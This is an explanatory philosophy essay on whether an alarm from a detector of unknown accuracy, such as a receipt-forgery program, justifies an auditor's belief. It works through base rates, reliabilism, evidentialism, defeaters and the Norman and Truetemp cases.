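# Can a signal from an unvalidated detector justify an auditor's belief?

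## What an alarm of unknown accuracy leaves open

A detector is a device, animal or program that gives a signal, called an alarm, when some condition is supposedly present. Examples include smoke detectors, drug-sniffing dogs and programs that search accounts for fraud. People often rely on detectors without knowing how accurate they are, yet still have to decide what to believe when an alarm goes off. In epistemology, reliabilists hold that such a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that does in fact tend to produce true beliefs, while evidentialists hold that it is justified if the person's evidence supports it.

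The problem is pressing for auditors, meaning here anyone who must reach and defend a finding about someone else's conduct, accounts or systems. Suppose an auditor is checking a charity's expense claims. A program scans the receipts and puts a red mark, meaning "forged", on a hotel bill for £340. The auditor did not choose the program, its supplier publishes no accuracy figures, and nobody in the office has any. She has no other reason to suspect the bill or the employee who submitted it.

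She now faces three separate questions. Is she justified in believing that the bill is a forgery? Does she have a reason to inquire further, say by telephoning the hotel? Does she have a reason to make a finding, which means reporting that an employee submitted a forged bill? A telephone call takes five minutes, so a slight suspicion may be reason enough to make it. A finding could lead to the employee's dismissal, and the auditor would have to defend it before people who have no reason to share her confidence in the program. She can therefore have a reason to inquire without having a reason to make a finding or being justified in believing that the bill is a forgery.

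### What an alarm is worth when the rates are known

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The hit rate is how often it gives an alarm when the condition is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often it gives an alarm when the condition is absent. A third number, the base rate, describes the cases examined. It is the share of them that have the condition, whether or not the detector gives an alarm.

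Suppose the auditor does have these figures: 5% of the receipts that pass through the office are forgeries, and the program marks 90% of the forgeries and 5% of the genuine receipts. In a batch of 2,000 there will be about 100 forgeries, of which the program marks 90, and 1,900 genuine receipts, of which it marks 95. That makes 185 red marks, 90 of them on forgeries. A marked receipt therefore has a probability of about 49% of being forged.

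Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that governs such cases, gives the same answer more directly if one works in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is then:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate or, in the medical terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. Here the odds before the alarm are 5 to 95, or 1/19, and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Multiplying these gives odds after the alarm of 18/19, or a probability of 18/37, again about 49%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, because the detector would then mark forged and genuine receipts at the same rate.

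The mark in this example is strong evidence in that it multiplies the odds of forgery by 18 and raises the probability from 5% to 49%, but it still doesn't make forgery more likely than not. Bayesians, who model belief in degrees that obey the rules of probability, distinguish incremental evidence, which is the amount by which a piece of data raises a probability, from total evidence, which determines the resulting probability. An auditor who hears that the program "catches 90% of forgeries" and concludes that a marked receipt is 90% likely to be forged has neglected the base rate. With the same program, the probability would be about 15% at a base rate of 1% and about 89% at a base rate of 30%.

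The effect becomes extreme when the condition is rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the example of a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the hit rate to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2%. For rare conditions, then, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the hit rate, though people tend to ask about the hit rate.

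### Accurate, validated, and known to be validated

Accuracy figures come from validation, in which testers check a detector's signals against cases whose true state they know independently of the detector. Axelsson defines the detection rate this way, as the rate testers get by running the detector on scenarios they know to be intrusions. To validate the receipt program, testers might forge some bills themselves and ask hotels to confirm others. They could not count a bill as forged just because the program had marked it.

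A detector can be accurate even if nobody has validated it. The receipt program may have an excellent hit rate and hardly any false alarms even if its makers have never tested it. A testing laboratory might also have validated the program and found it accurate without the auditor knowing. If the laboratory's report is in a drawer at the supplier's office, the auditor is no better informed than before the validation.

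In the sense that matters for the auditor, a detector is unvalidated if the person relying on it does not know how accurate it is. The same program can therefore be validated for the laboratory and unvalidated for the auditor. Calling it unvalidated does not imply that it is inaccurate. For all she knows, its likelihood ratio could be 180 or 1.

### Two accounts of justified belief

The best-known form of reliabilism is process reliabilism. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, began with examples of bad ways to form a belief, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and good ways, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning. He proposed that the bad ways are all unreliable, meaning that they tend to produce error a large part of the time. In its simplest form, his theory is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends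 to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gave no exact threshold for reliability because he thought the ordinary idea of justification has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold presumably quite a bit above one half.

Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of the belief-forming process, so the program is not part of the auditor's process. The auditor's step from "the program marked this bill" to "this bill is forged" has to be reliable. Since that step starts from a belief, Goldman would ask whether it mostly yields true beliefs when it starts from true ones, which he called conditional reliability, and whether the starting beliefs are themselves justified. In the worked example, an auditor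 who believed "forged" at every red mark would be right only 90 times in 185, which is not reliable, even though the program has a hit rate of 90%. If 30% of the bills were forged, the same auditor would be right about 89% of the time.

It is also unclear how to describe the auditor's process. "Believing what a computer program reports" and "believing this program's marks on hotel bills" may both fit, and they may differ greatly in reliability. Philosophers now call this the generality problem. Goldman acknowledged it but had no precise rule for choosing a description.

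Feldman and Conee (1985) defended the rival account in *Evidentialism*. On their principle, an attitude towards a proposition, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment, is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that something green is ahead. Nobody has evidence that favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd one, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgment. Suspension is also a serious option for the auditor, who can decline to believe that the bill is forged without believing that it is genuine.

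For evidentialists, the program's accuracy matters only in so far as the auditor has evidence about it. Her evidence consists of the red mark, her general knowledge of software and offices, and whatever she knows about hotel bills and this charity's staff. It does not include the laboratory report in the drawer.

This contrast is usually an instance of the wider one between internalism and externalism. Internalists hold that only certain things can make a belief justified. On one version, these are things the believer can discover by introspection or reflection; on another, they are the believer's own mental states. Externalists deny this. Reliabilism is an externalist view because the auditor cannot discover by reflection how often beliefs formed in her way turn out true. Goldman accepted that a person can therefore have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. Beddor (2026)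 notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that evidentialists need not be internalists, since much depends on what they count as evidence, though most have been.

### Support, basing and defeaters

A person can have good evidence for a proposition but believe it for some other reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of Jones, who sees a blue jay in her back yard. What she sees supports the proposition that there is at least one animal in the yard. If she believes that proposition only because a notorious liar asserted it, her belief does not rest on that support. Epistemologists say that the proposition has propositional justification for her, but her belief lacks doxastic justification.

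The same can happen in an audit. Suppose the auditor knows that the hotel was closed for repairs on the date shown on the bill. She then has good evidence that the bill is forged. But if she believes this only because she dislikes the employee, something is wrong with her belief, even though her evidence supports it. Feldman and Conee deal with such cases by adding the notion of a well-founded belief. Such a belief fits the person's evidence, the person holds it on the basis of fitting evidence, and the person has no wider body of evidence that counts against it. They point out that simple reliabilism is better compared with this notion than with their account of justification, since reliabilists also ask how an actual belief came about.

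A belief can also lose its justification. Information that takes it away is called a defeater, and epistemologists, following the philosopher John Pollock, distinguish two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the ground for the belief does not indicate whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there, which gives her a rebutting defeater. A visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets and gets an undercutting defeater when the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The visitor has no reason to think that the widgets are some other colour, but their red look no longer indicates that they are red.

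If the hotel confirms that it issued the bill, the auditor has a rebutting defeater for the belief that it is forged. If a technician tells her that the program marks every bill with a coffee stain, and this bill has one, she has an undercutting defeater. The mark no longer counts as evidence, and she is back at the base rate, with no special reason to think the bill genuine. Defeat may also be partial. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, uses the term for a partial as well as a complete loss of the support that a ground provides. A technician who said that coffee stains cause some of the marks would weaken the evidence without cancelling it.

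Reliabilists need defeaters as much as evidentialists do. Goldman imagined a man who accurately remembers being seven years old. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are inventions, but he goes on believing his memories. His memory is reliable, yet his beliefs do not seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it too. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and thinking through what it implies. He did not require people to gather new evidence.

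The auditor's lack of accuracy figures does not fit neatly under either kind of defeater. It is not evidence that the bill is genuine, and unlike the remark about coffee stains, it is not evidence that the program's marks are unrelated to forgery.

### How one alarm can divide the two schools

Suppose two auditors in different offices have the same training and see the same screen, with a hotel bill marked by the program. Neither has any figures on the program's accuracy or any hint of how well it works in their office. Each goes straight from the mark to the belief that the bill is forged. In one office, nine out of ten marked bills are forgeries. In the other, a corrupted file has made the program mark bills at random, so only one marked bill in twenty is a forgery, the same proportion as among all the bills.

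On simple reliabilism, if the relevant process is believing the marks of the program on one's own desk, the belief in the first office is justified and the belief in the second is not. An internalist evidentialist must say that both beliefs are justified or that neither is, because the two auditors have the same evidence. Which verdict is right depends on how much support a mark from an unfamiliar program provides by itself. The evidentialist may well say that both auditors should suspend judgment, and would then disagree with the reliabilist only about the first office, where the program works. Critics of reliabilism have mostly used cases like this, in which a belief is reliable but the believer has no evidence that it is. The usual example is a clairvoyant.

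An evidentialist can also accept a belief as justified when a reliabilist does not. Suppose the auditor with the corrupted program has read a convincing validation report that the supplier invented. Her evidence now supports her belief, but her habit of believing the program's marks produces mostly errors. A reliabilist who evaluates that habit will call the belief unjustified. A reliabilist who describes the process as trusting professional test reports, most of which are honest, can agree with the evidentialist. What a reliabilist should say about an alarm therefore depends partly on how the generality problem is resolved.

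Neither school's verdict on the belief settles whether the auditor should telephone the hotel. Goldman allows that a belief can be justified even though further evidence would change the believer's mind. Feldman and Conee say that their principle doesn't imply anything about what someone must do to pursue the truth rationally. They discuss the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's example of a young physicist who is so absorbed in admiring his own paper that he fails to notice a colleague's devastating objection. On their view, if he really heard nothing, his belief in his theory remains as justified as it was, and his fault is in how he conducts his inquiry. They likewise separate justification from practical and moral reasons, since a belief can fit the evidence and still be harmful to hold. An auditor who rightly suspends judgment about the hotel bill might therefore still be wrong not to telephone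 the hotel.

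## The clairvoyant and the man with a hidden thermometer

When critics of reliabilism cite a clairvoyant, it is usually Norman, a character the philosopher Laurence BonJour introduced in 1980. Norman has a clairvoyant power that is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. Nothing he has seen, heard or read bears on where the President is. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it under the conditions in which that power is completely reliable.

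Norman's power is an accurate detector that he has not validated. According to simple reliabilism, his belief is still justified, because a reliable process is sufficient for justification. BonJour held that the belief is unjustified. If he was right, reliability is not sufficient. The case leaves open whether reliability is necessary. That is the issue when someone has good reason to trust a source that is in fact unreliable, as the Post Office's auditors arguably had.

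### BonJour's dilemma

BonJour argued that Norman is irrational whether or not he believes that he is clairvoyant.

Suppose Norman does believe that he is clairvoyant. He has no reason to think that he has this power, or even that anyone could have it, so the belief is irrational. BonJour added that it does not come from a reliable process, so a reliabilist could not defend it either. Norman's belief about the President depends on his belief that he is clairvoyant, in that he would give up the first if he became convinced that he had no such power. BonJour concluded that the belief about the President is irrational too.

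Now suppose that Norman does not believe he is clairvoyant. Then, as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is. BonJour thought this was reason enough for Norman to dismiss his belief about the President's location as an unfounded hunch, and that keeping it would be irrational and irresponsible. He held that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that someone who does so cannot go on believing a thing that he knows he has no reliable means of finding out.

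Both halves of the argument have a weak point. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, notes that BonJour also denied that Norman's belief in his own powers is his reason for the belief about the President, which came to him without inference. It is then unclear how the irrationality of the first belief makes the second irrational. Perhaps Norman's confidence in his powers merely keeps him from scrutinising the hunch. The other half avoids this difficulty but depends on the duty to reflect. A reliabilist can agree that people should sometimes reflect on their beliefs and still deny that a belief is unjustified because it would not survive reflection.

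### A thermometer in the head

Most readers are sure that clairvoyance does not exist, and this may affect their verdict on Norman. Keith Lehrer's 1990 case replaces clairvoyance with a device. While operating on Mr Truetemp, an experimental surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer combined with a small computer, without telling him. The device senses the temperature through a pinhead-sized tip on his scalp and causes him to think of the temperature it has recorded. It also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. Truetemp is slightly puzzled at how often he thinks about the temperature, but he never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks and accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is.

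Lehrer asked whether Truetemp knows this and answered "Surely not." Beddor adapts the case to ask about justification. In his version, Truetemp believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. Ordinary people cannot tell the temperature so precisely, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different.

Beddor points out that a reply that might work for Norman does not help with Truetemp. Some reliabilists propose judging a process by how well it does in our own world, or in conditions that are normal for it, rather than in the believer's world. People in our world who form beliefs about distant events from hunches tend to be wrong, so these reliabilists can call Norman's belief unjustified. But nobody in our world has an implant like Truetemp's, and in the situations most like ours in which somebody did, it would work. Its normal conditions are presumably the ones the surgeon designed it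 for, and it works in those too.

### Whether Norman has evidence against himself

Goldman replied in 1986 that it is hard to imagine Norman as BonJour described him, with no evidence for or against his being clairvoyant. Norman ought to reason that, if he were clairvoyant, he would by now have noticed himself forming beliefs he could not explain, most of which turned out to be true when he checked. Since he has noticed no such pattern, he should conclude that he is not clairvoyant. On this reply Norman has an undercutting defeater, because his evidence counts against the source of his belief but leaves open where the President is.

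The strength of this defeater depends on how likely Norman was to notice a clairvoyant power if he had one. Suppose that a clairvoyant of his age would have a 90% chance of having noticed signs of the power, and that nobody without the power would find any. Finding no signs is then ten times as probable if Norman lacks the power as if he has it, which divides the odds that he has it by ten. But if the belief about the President is the first his clairvoyance has produced, he has had no chance to notice any signs, and their absence leaves the odds unchanged.

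Beddor strengthens the reply with evidence that even a first-time clairvoyant would have. Norman presumably has no evidence that anyone else is clairvoyant and, if he is like most people, has heard of self-proclaimed clairvoyants who turned out to be cranks. Truetemp similarly knows how unlikely it is that a person has a thermometer hidden in his head, and hence that he himself can sense the temperature to half a degree.

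Beddor tests the reply by imagining Baby Norman, who is too young to have any of this evidence. Lying in his crib, Norman sees his mother standing over him, hears the dog barking and, through reliable clairvoyance, believes that his father is in the kitchen. He has never had an opportunity to check his clairvoyance, so he cannot be ignoring the results of a check. Beddor is inclined to think that the baby's belief is justified, and thinks that it is at least better justified than the adult's. If so, the problem with the adult's belief is the evidence against it, as Goldman held.

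Beddor grants that some people may find the baby's clairvoyant belief less justified than his belief that his mother is there. An internalist could also argue that readers who call the clairvoyant belief justified may only be excusing the baby. BonJour accused Norman of irresponsibility, and nobody thinks a baby irresponsible for failing to examine his beliefs.

The reply also requires reliabilists to explain defeat in their own terms. Goldman wanted to explain justification without relying on notions such as evidence, and a defeater is a piece of evidence. His condition about other available processes, which he used for the man with the supposed amnesia, was an attempt at such an explanation. Beddor argues that the condition fails when a defeater is itself defeated. Dina sees a red sculpture at an exhibition. A staff member tells her that it is a white sculpture under hidden red lights,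 and then the curator tells her that the staff member has confused it with another exhibit. Dina seems justified once more in believing that the sculpture is red. But she could still have used the generally reliable process of believing the staff member, which would have led her to give up her belief. Goldman's condition therefore wrongly counts the belief as defeated.

Beddor's own theory treats the inputs to a person's reliable processes as that person's reasons for belief. A defeater is a further reason, which other reasons can defeat. On this theory, the curator's remark defeats the staff member's objection, so what Dina sees justifies her belief again.

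### Where the power comes from and how it fits in

Other reliabilists accept that Norman's belief is unjustified but look for the fault in his clairvoyance. Jack Lyons (2009) suggested that Norman's power seems to be a recent accident, perhaps from "a recent encounter with radioactive waste". Truetemp's implant is plainly recent. Lyons therefore added the condition that a justified belief, if it is not inferred from other beliefs, must come from what he called a primal system, roughly a specialised mental faculty that develops through some combination of learning and innate constraints. Human vision qualifies, but a newly implanted device does not.

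In support, Lyons described Nyrmoon, who belongs to an alien species that has evolved reliable clairvoyance. Its members pick up faint energy signals from distant events and experience them as strong hunches. Nyrmoon is so unreflective that he has never formed any belief about how reliable his hunches are. He has a hunch that his president is in Nu Yark, a city on his planet, and he believes it. Lyons thought that Nyrmoon's belief is justified, unlike Norman's, because their powers have different origins.

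Beddor doubts that origin matters so much and imagines Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon. A birth defect deprives her of her species' clairvoyance, but an hour after her birth, radioactive waste happens to give her an even more reliable form of it. Lyons's view implies that Nyrmoon's belief is justified and Noramoon's is not, but Beddor finds them equally justified.

A simpler explanation of Lyons's example is that Nyrmoon seems better off than Norman because he has evidence that Norman lacks. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (Ghijsen 2016) proposes an account of the Norman and Truetemp cases based on defeat. Beddor reports that Ghijsen has also pointed out that readers naturally assume that Nyrmoon has used his clairvoyance before and that it has served him well. Readers can also assume that he has seen it work for others of his kind. If the story is changed so that he has no such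 experience and no reason to think that his species is clairvoyant, it is much less obvious that his belief is justified.

In John Greco's version of reliabilism, a justified belief must come from stable and reliable dispositions that belong to the person's cognitive character and are well integrated with their other dispositions. A power is less well integrated if it produces only a few beliefs, with little connection to the person's other beliefs. This seems to describe Norman's clairvoyance, but only because BonJour mentioned a single hunch. Greco acknowledged that Norman might have clairvoyant beliefs every day, all of them consistent with what he sees and hears.

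Greco's further test is whether the power responds to counterevidence. A well-integrated Norman would be disposed not to accept his hunch when he had evidence against it. But Goldman had asked whether Norman has any such evidence, and if he has none, the test gives no reason to reject his belief. Greco also observed that Truetemp believes the truth because the device is reliable, not because he is, and this point is harder to set aside.

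Ghijsen argues that earlier reliabilist replies fail and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, which concerns a belief's standing rather than its subject matter. He explains this defeat in terms of properly functioning monitoring mechanisms. His account relies less than Goldman's reply on reasoning that Norman ought to have done. It also suggests what might be wrong in the case of Truetemp, whose device makes him accept its output without reflection. If the standard is how Truetemp's monitoring would work when functioning properly, the surgeon cannot make Truetemp's belief justified by switching the monitoring off.

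The replies based on defeat are the most convincing of these, since differences in background evidence also explain much of what Lyons and Greco noticed. They support a form of reliabilism on which a reliably formed belief can lose its justification because of evidence about its source, so they do not show that reliability is sufficient by itself. Some philosophers go further and hold that a justified belief needs supporting evidence, as Juan Comesaña does in a theory that combines reliabilism with evidentialism.

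### Having a thought and accepting it

Nagel questions whether the cases describe reliably formed but unjustified beliefs. In Lehrer's story, the device causes Truetemp to think of a temperature, but he believes that it is 104 degrees only when he accepts the thought. BonJour later retold his own case with a clairvoyant called Amanda. Beliefs occur to her "spontaneously and forcefully", and she then generally accepts them. Nagel argues that the cases are ambiguous because the acceptance may or may not be part of how the belief was formed.

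If the acceptance is part of the process, a reliabilist has to ask whether it is reliable too. Nagel draws on the psychological distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slower, controlled thinking, which works on material the thinker has consciously in mind. People use both kinds to judge whether an idea comes from memory, perception or imagination. Somebody who is asked what she had for breakfast normally answers without effort, but if the police ask her after a fatal poisoning, she will try to reconstruct the morning step by step. An odd or unexpected thought also tends to prompt this slower checking.

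Careful checking is reliable only if the person has suitable material to check. Truetemp and Amanda have none, yet they accept their thoughts. Truetemp would accept the device's readings just as readily if they were too high or too low, and he is lucky that they are right. Nagel holds that reliability depends on what a process tends to produce, and a run of true beliefs does not guarantee it. On this reading, reliabilists can agree with BonJour and Lehrer that the beliefs are unjustified, because the complete process is unreliable.

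A critic could add a fail-safe to the story, so that the device makes Truetemp accept its readings while they are accurate and is switched off when they are not. Nagel answers that acceptance, as we know it from our own thinking, works on what is conscious, and that the fail-safe is an arbitrary addition to it. This answer is open to dispute because the generality problem returns. Nagel treats the relevant process as acceptance in general, while the critic will describe it as acceptance controlled by a fail-safe, which is reliable.

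Nagel has another answer for readers who take the acceptance as hypothetical, a way of asking how the belief would fare if its owner reflected on it. On this reading, BonJour's argument shows at most that Norman would be wrong to keep his belief after reflecting on it, not that he was wrong to form it. People recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features they went by, and nobody calls their belief unjustified. Nagel adds that people tend to project their own concerns onto others, so a reader who is wondering what grounds Norman has will find it hard to assess him as someone who has never considered the question.

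### How ordinary readers judge Truetemp

Lehrer expected everyone to agree that Truetemp lacks knowledge. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested how people without philosophical training respond to a similar case in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*. A falling rock hits a man called Charles and alters his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, though he is unaware of this. Some weeks later he comes to believe that his room is 71 degrees, and it is. Participants rated the claim that he knows this on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

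The experimenters varied what participants read before the case about Charles. Those who read about Charles first gave an average rating of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among those who had just read a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor learns from a leading journal that mixing two disinfectants produces poisonous gas. It was 3.2 among those who had just read about a man whose "special feeling" that a coin will land heads is right about half the time. Swain and colleagues concluded that such unstable verdicts cannot serve as evidence in philosophy.

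Later experiments have mostly failed to confirm this. Ziółkowski's *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) covers three attempts to repeat the finding, one in Polish and two in English. In all three, the preceding story made no difference to the ratings. A larger experiment with 1,626 participants produced average ratings of 3.61 for the Charles case alone, 3.47 after the chemistry professor and 3.53 after the coin. When the same researchers asked 740 people for a yes or no instead, 39% said Charles knew the temperature if they read only his case, 41% after the professor and 57% after the coin. The coin story may therefore have had some effect in that version, but the professor story did not have the effect Swain and colleagues had reported.

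The newer figures cast doubt on the supposed instability, but they also show that many people disagree with Lehrer. On the five-point scale, the average participant leaned slightly towards saying that Charles knows. When asked a yes-or-no question, most of those who read only his case said that he does not. Participants were asked about knowledge, and they might have answered differently about justification. Still, a theory of justification should not rest heavily on the assumption that everyone finds it obvious that Charles lacks knowledge.

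### The auditor has to infer

Like Norman, the auditor with the marked hotel bill has a source that may be very accurate, but she has no figures to show it. Norman simply finds himself with a belief, whereas she sees a red mark on the bill and knows that it came from a program written to pick out forgeries. Truetemp's device has a purpose too, but he doesn't know that the device exists. The auditor can at least say how she might have found out that the bill is forged, so the second half of BonJour's dilemma does not apply to her as it stands.

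She also lacks most of the evidence that counts against Norman. Her experience gives her no reason to think that programs cannot detect forged receipts. But she might borrow Goldman's reasoning and ask why the supplier of an accurate program would publish no accuracy figures. Suppose that 60% of the suppliers of accurate programs publish figures and 20% of the suppliers of inaccurate ones do. Then 40% of the first group and 80% of the second publish nothing, so the absence of figures halves the odds that this program is accurate. That gives her a reason for caution, though a much weaker one than Norman has.

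The main difference is that Truetemp relies on his detector directly, while the auditor relies on hers by inference. Goldman's theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, distinguishes basic from non-basic beliefs. A basic belief comes from a process that takes no other beliefs as inputs, and it is justified if that process is reliable. Truetemp's belief about the temperature is basic, at least if the device produces it without any reasoning on his part. A non-basic belief comes from other beliefs, which Goldman requires to be justified too. The auditor believes that the program marked the bill and that its marks usually indicate forgery, and she infers from these beliefs that the bill is forged. Both must therefore be justified for her conclusion to be justified.

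The first half of BonJour's dilemma fits the auditor better than it fits Norman. BonJour denied that Norman's belief in his own clairvoyance was his reason for believing that the President was in New York, but the auditor's belief about the program is part of her reason for thinking that the bill is forged. If her belief about the program is unjustified, so is her conclusion, and a reliabilist can say so without accepting any duty to reflect.

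An auditor might skip the premise about the program and infer "forged" directly from "marked", as the two auditors in different offices did. Beddor's theory allows such inferences. Someone who sees the sun setting can infer that night will soon fall, and has a reason to believe it because the inference is conditionally reliable. They don't first need a belief about the reliability of sunsets. By the same rule, if an auditor's program is accurate and forgeries are common enough in her office, she would have a reason to believe that a marked bill is forged, even if she had never thought about the program's accuracy.

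It is hard to do that while deciding whether to make a finding. A finding of forgery is unusual and has serious consequences, and on Nagel's account people switch from automatic to careful thinking under those conditions. Once the auditor asks why the red mark should count against the employee, her answer has to include something about the program. She is then basing her conclusion on what she consciously has in mind, and a reliabilist who follows Nagel will require that basis to be adequate.

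Knowing the program's purpose gives the auditor part of what she needs. People who build detectors usually try to make them work, and offices have some incentive to get rid of useless ones. This supports the premise that the program is more likely to mark a forged receipt than a genuine one, so its likelihood ratio is above 1. To conclude that the bill is probably forged, she needs a stronger premise. If 5% of the receipts are forgeries, the likelihood ratio must be above 19 before a marked receipt is more likely than not to be forged, and she can't infer that level of accuracy from the program's purpose.

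Reliabilists and evidentialists can still disagree about what would justify the stronger premise. An evidentialist will say it must fit the auditor's evidence. A reliabilist may consider it justified if the auditor acquired it by a reliable process, such as believing a well-informed colleague, even if she can no longer remember who told her or why. But if she merely guesses that the program is accurate enough, both will say she isn't justified in believing the bill is forged, even if the program has never marked a genuine bill.

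## The trainee doctor and the unrecognised symptom

An auditor who concludes "forged" directly from a red mark treats the mark as evidence without any view of how well such marks indicate forgery. In an example from Beddor, a trainee doctor takes the same step with a far better indicator. His patient has a pattern of symptoms, but he hasn't studied the material and has no idea what would cause them. Only one condition can, so the patient very probably has it.

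This pattern of symptoms is a nearly ideal detector, because people without the condition practically never show it. Unlike Norman, who had no evidence about where the President was, the trainee can see his evidence. Even so, if he came to believe the patient had the condition, he would seem to be guessing.

Beddor adapted the case from Comesaña's *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* (2018), which argues against a kind of theory that Comesaña had helped to develop. The examples in that paper concern people with no training. In one, you see that a leaf has a certain shape, and a certain proportion of leaves with that shape come from oaks, but you know nothing about oaks. In another, you see a patient whose symptoms accompany some disease at a fixed rate, but you are not a physician. If the rate is 70% and you happen to be 70% confident that the patient has the disease, your confidence matches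 the rate exactly but is not justified.

### Support as reliable indication

Feldman and Conee say little about why evidence fits one belief and not another. Reliabilism offers an explanation. In the 3:16am interview *The Epistemology of Rational Candy*, Comesaña said, roughly, that on his earlier view a belief is justified if and only if it fits the person's evidence, and evidence fits a belief if and only if believing it on the basis of that evidence is a reliable process.

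Stated with probabilities, the theory has four conditions for a justified belief:

1. The person has some evidence.
2. The belief rests on that evidence.
3. Given that evidence, the probability that the belief is true reaches some threshold.
4. The person has no larger body of evidence on which that probability falls below the threshold.

The fourth condition deals with defeaters, such as the technician's remark about coffee stains.

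This theory seemed to solve two of reliabilism's problems. It gives a rule for describing the process behind a belief, which reliabilists need to answer the generality problem. The process is always "believing this on the basis of that evidence", so the auditor's process is believing that a bill is forged because the program marked it. The theory also explains what is wrong with Norman's belief, which pops into his head and is based on no evidence.

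Beddor doubts both solutions. Norman's hunches might come with a ringing in the ears that only a reliable clairvoyant hears. He would then have evidence that indicates the truth extremely well, yet his belief seems no better justified. The generality problem also remains, because one can describe evidence as broadly or narrowly as a process. Beddor imagines Smith, who sees a leaf with five deeply separated lobes and believes that it comes from a maple. If maples alone could produce exactly that experience, her belief rests on a perfect indicator. But Smith doesn't know that maple leaves have five lobes, and she would have believed the same of a leaf with four. An auditor is in the same position if she reacts to any coloured mark and happens to be looking at one that only an accurate program makes.

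### Why indication was not enough

The probability in Comesaña's third condition needs an interpretation. Weng Hong Tang, Jeff Dunn, Richard Pettigrew and others have proposed similar theories of justified degrees of confidence that use objective probabilities. Pettigrew means the probability that an event of one type occurs given an event of another, such as a block of ice melting when it is in warm water. These probabilities depend on how the world works, whether or not anyone knows it. On such a theory, 70% confidence that a patient has the disease is justified if it is based on the symptoms and the objective probability of the disease given those symptoms is 70%.

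Comesaña's leaf and patient are counterexamples to this. He adds that basing your confidence on the leaf's shape doesn't help, since that only makes it more obvious that you were lucky.

A defender could reply that someone who knows nothing about oaks can't base a belief about oaks on the shape of a leaf. The shape may cause the belief, but basing also requires appreciating how the evidence bears on it. Comesaña answers that reliabilists should be uncomfortable with this requirement, which sounds internalist, and that it would not save the theory anyway. If you merely happen to think that 70% of such leaves come from oaks, your confidence is no more justified than before, so the appreciation must itself be justified. If its justification ultimately comes from evidence that justifies a belief without any appreciation of its bearing, the original objection returns. If it ultimately comes from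 an appreciation that is justified without evidence, that contradicts these theories, on which every justified attitude rests on evidence.

Evidence can also support a belief that it does not indicate. Comesaña imagines an environment that puts pressure on bird species to have different colours, so that the objective probability that all ravens are black falls as the number of observed black ravens grows. Someone who didn't know this would still be irrational if each black raven she saw made her doubt more strongly that all ravens are black. The example is related to philosopher Stewart Cohen's case of a person whom an evil demon systematically deceives. Her perceptual beliefs seem justified although they are unreliable, which suggests that reliability is not necessary for justification.

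According to Comesaña, these cases share a cause. Objective probabilities of this kind depend on contingent regularities, and it is rational to match your confidence to a regularity only after learning about it. Learning involves rational belief, so the regularity can't explain why beliefs are rational to begin with. If he is right, the receipt program's real hit rate and false-alarm rate do nothing by themselves to justify the auditor's belief.

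### What the change cost

Comesaña kept the structure of his theory but now uses evidential probability in it. Evidential probability determines how confident it is rational to be in a hypothesis, both before any evidence comes in and given certain evidence. It doesn't depend on what any particular person thinks and, unlike objective probability, it doesn't vary with the regularities of the world. The symptoms the trainee sees may make the condition almost certain in objective probability while hardly raising its evidential probability for someone with his background.

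With this change, neither the trainee nor Norman can be a counterexample. If a person's evidence makes a belief highly probable but the belief is not justified, the probability was not evidential. Comesaña acknowledges that this may look too easy, because evidential probability simply encodes when attitudes are justified and he has no independent way of specifying it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to define it by the form of sentences alone, and Michael Titelbaum has argued that it doesn't exist. Comesaña thinks the alternative is a subjectivism on which any reaction to the evidence can be rational, and he finds that unbelievable.

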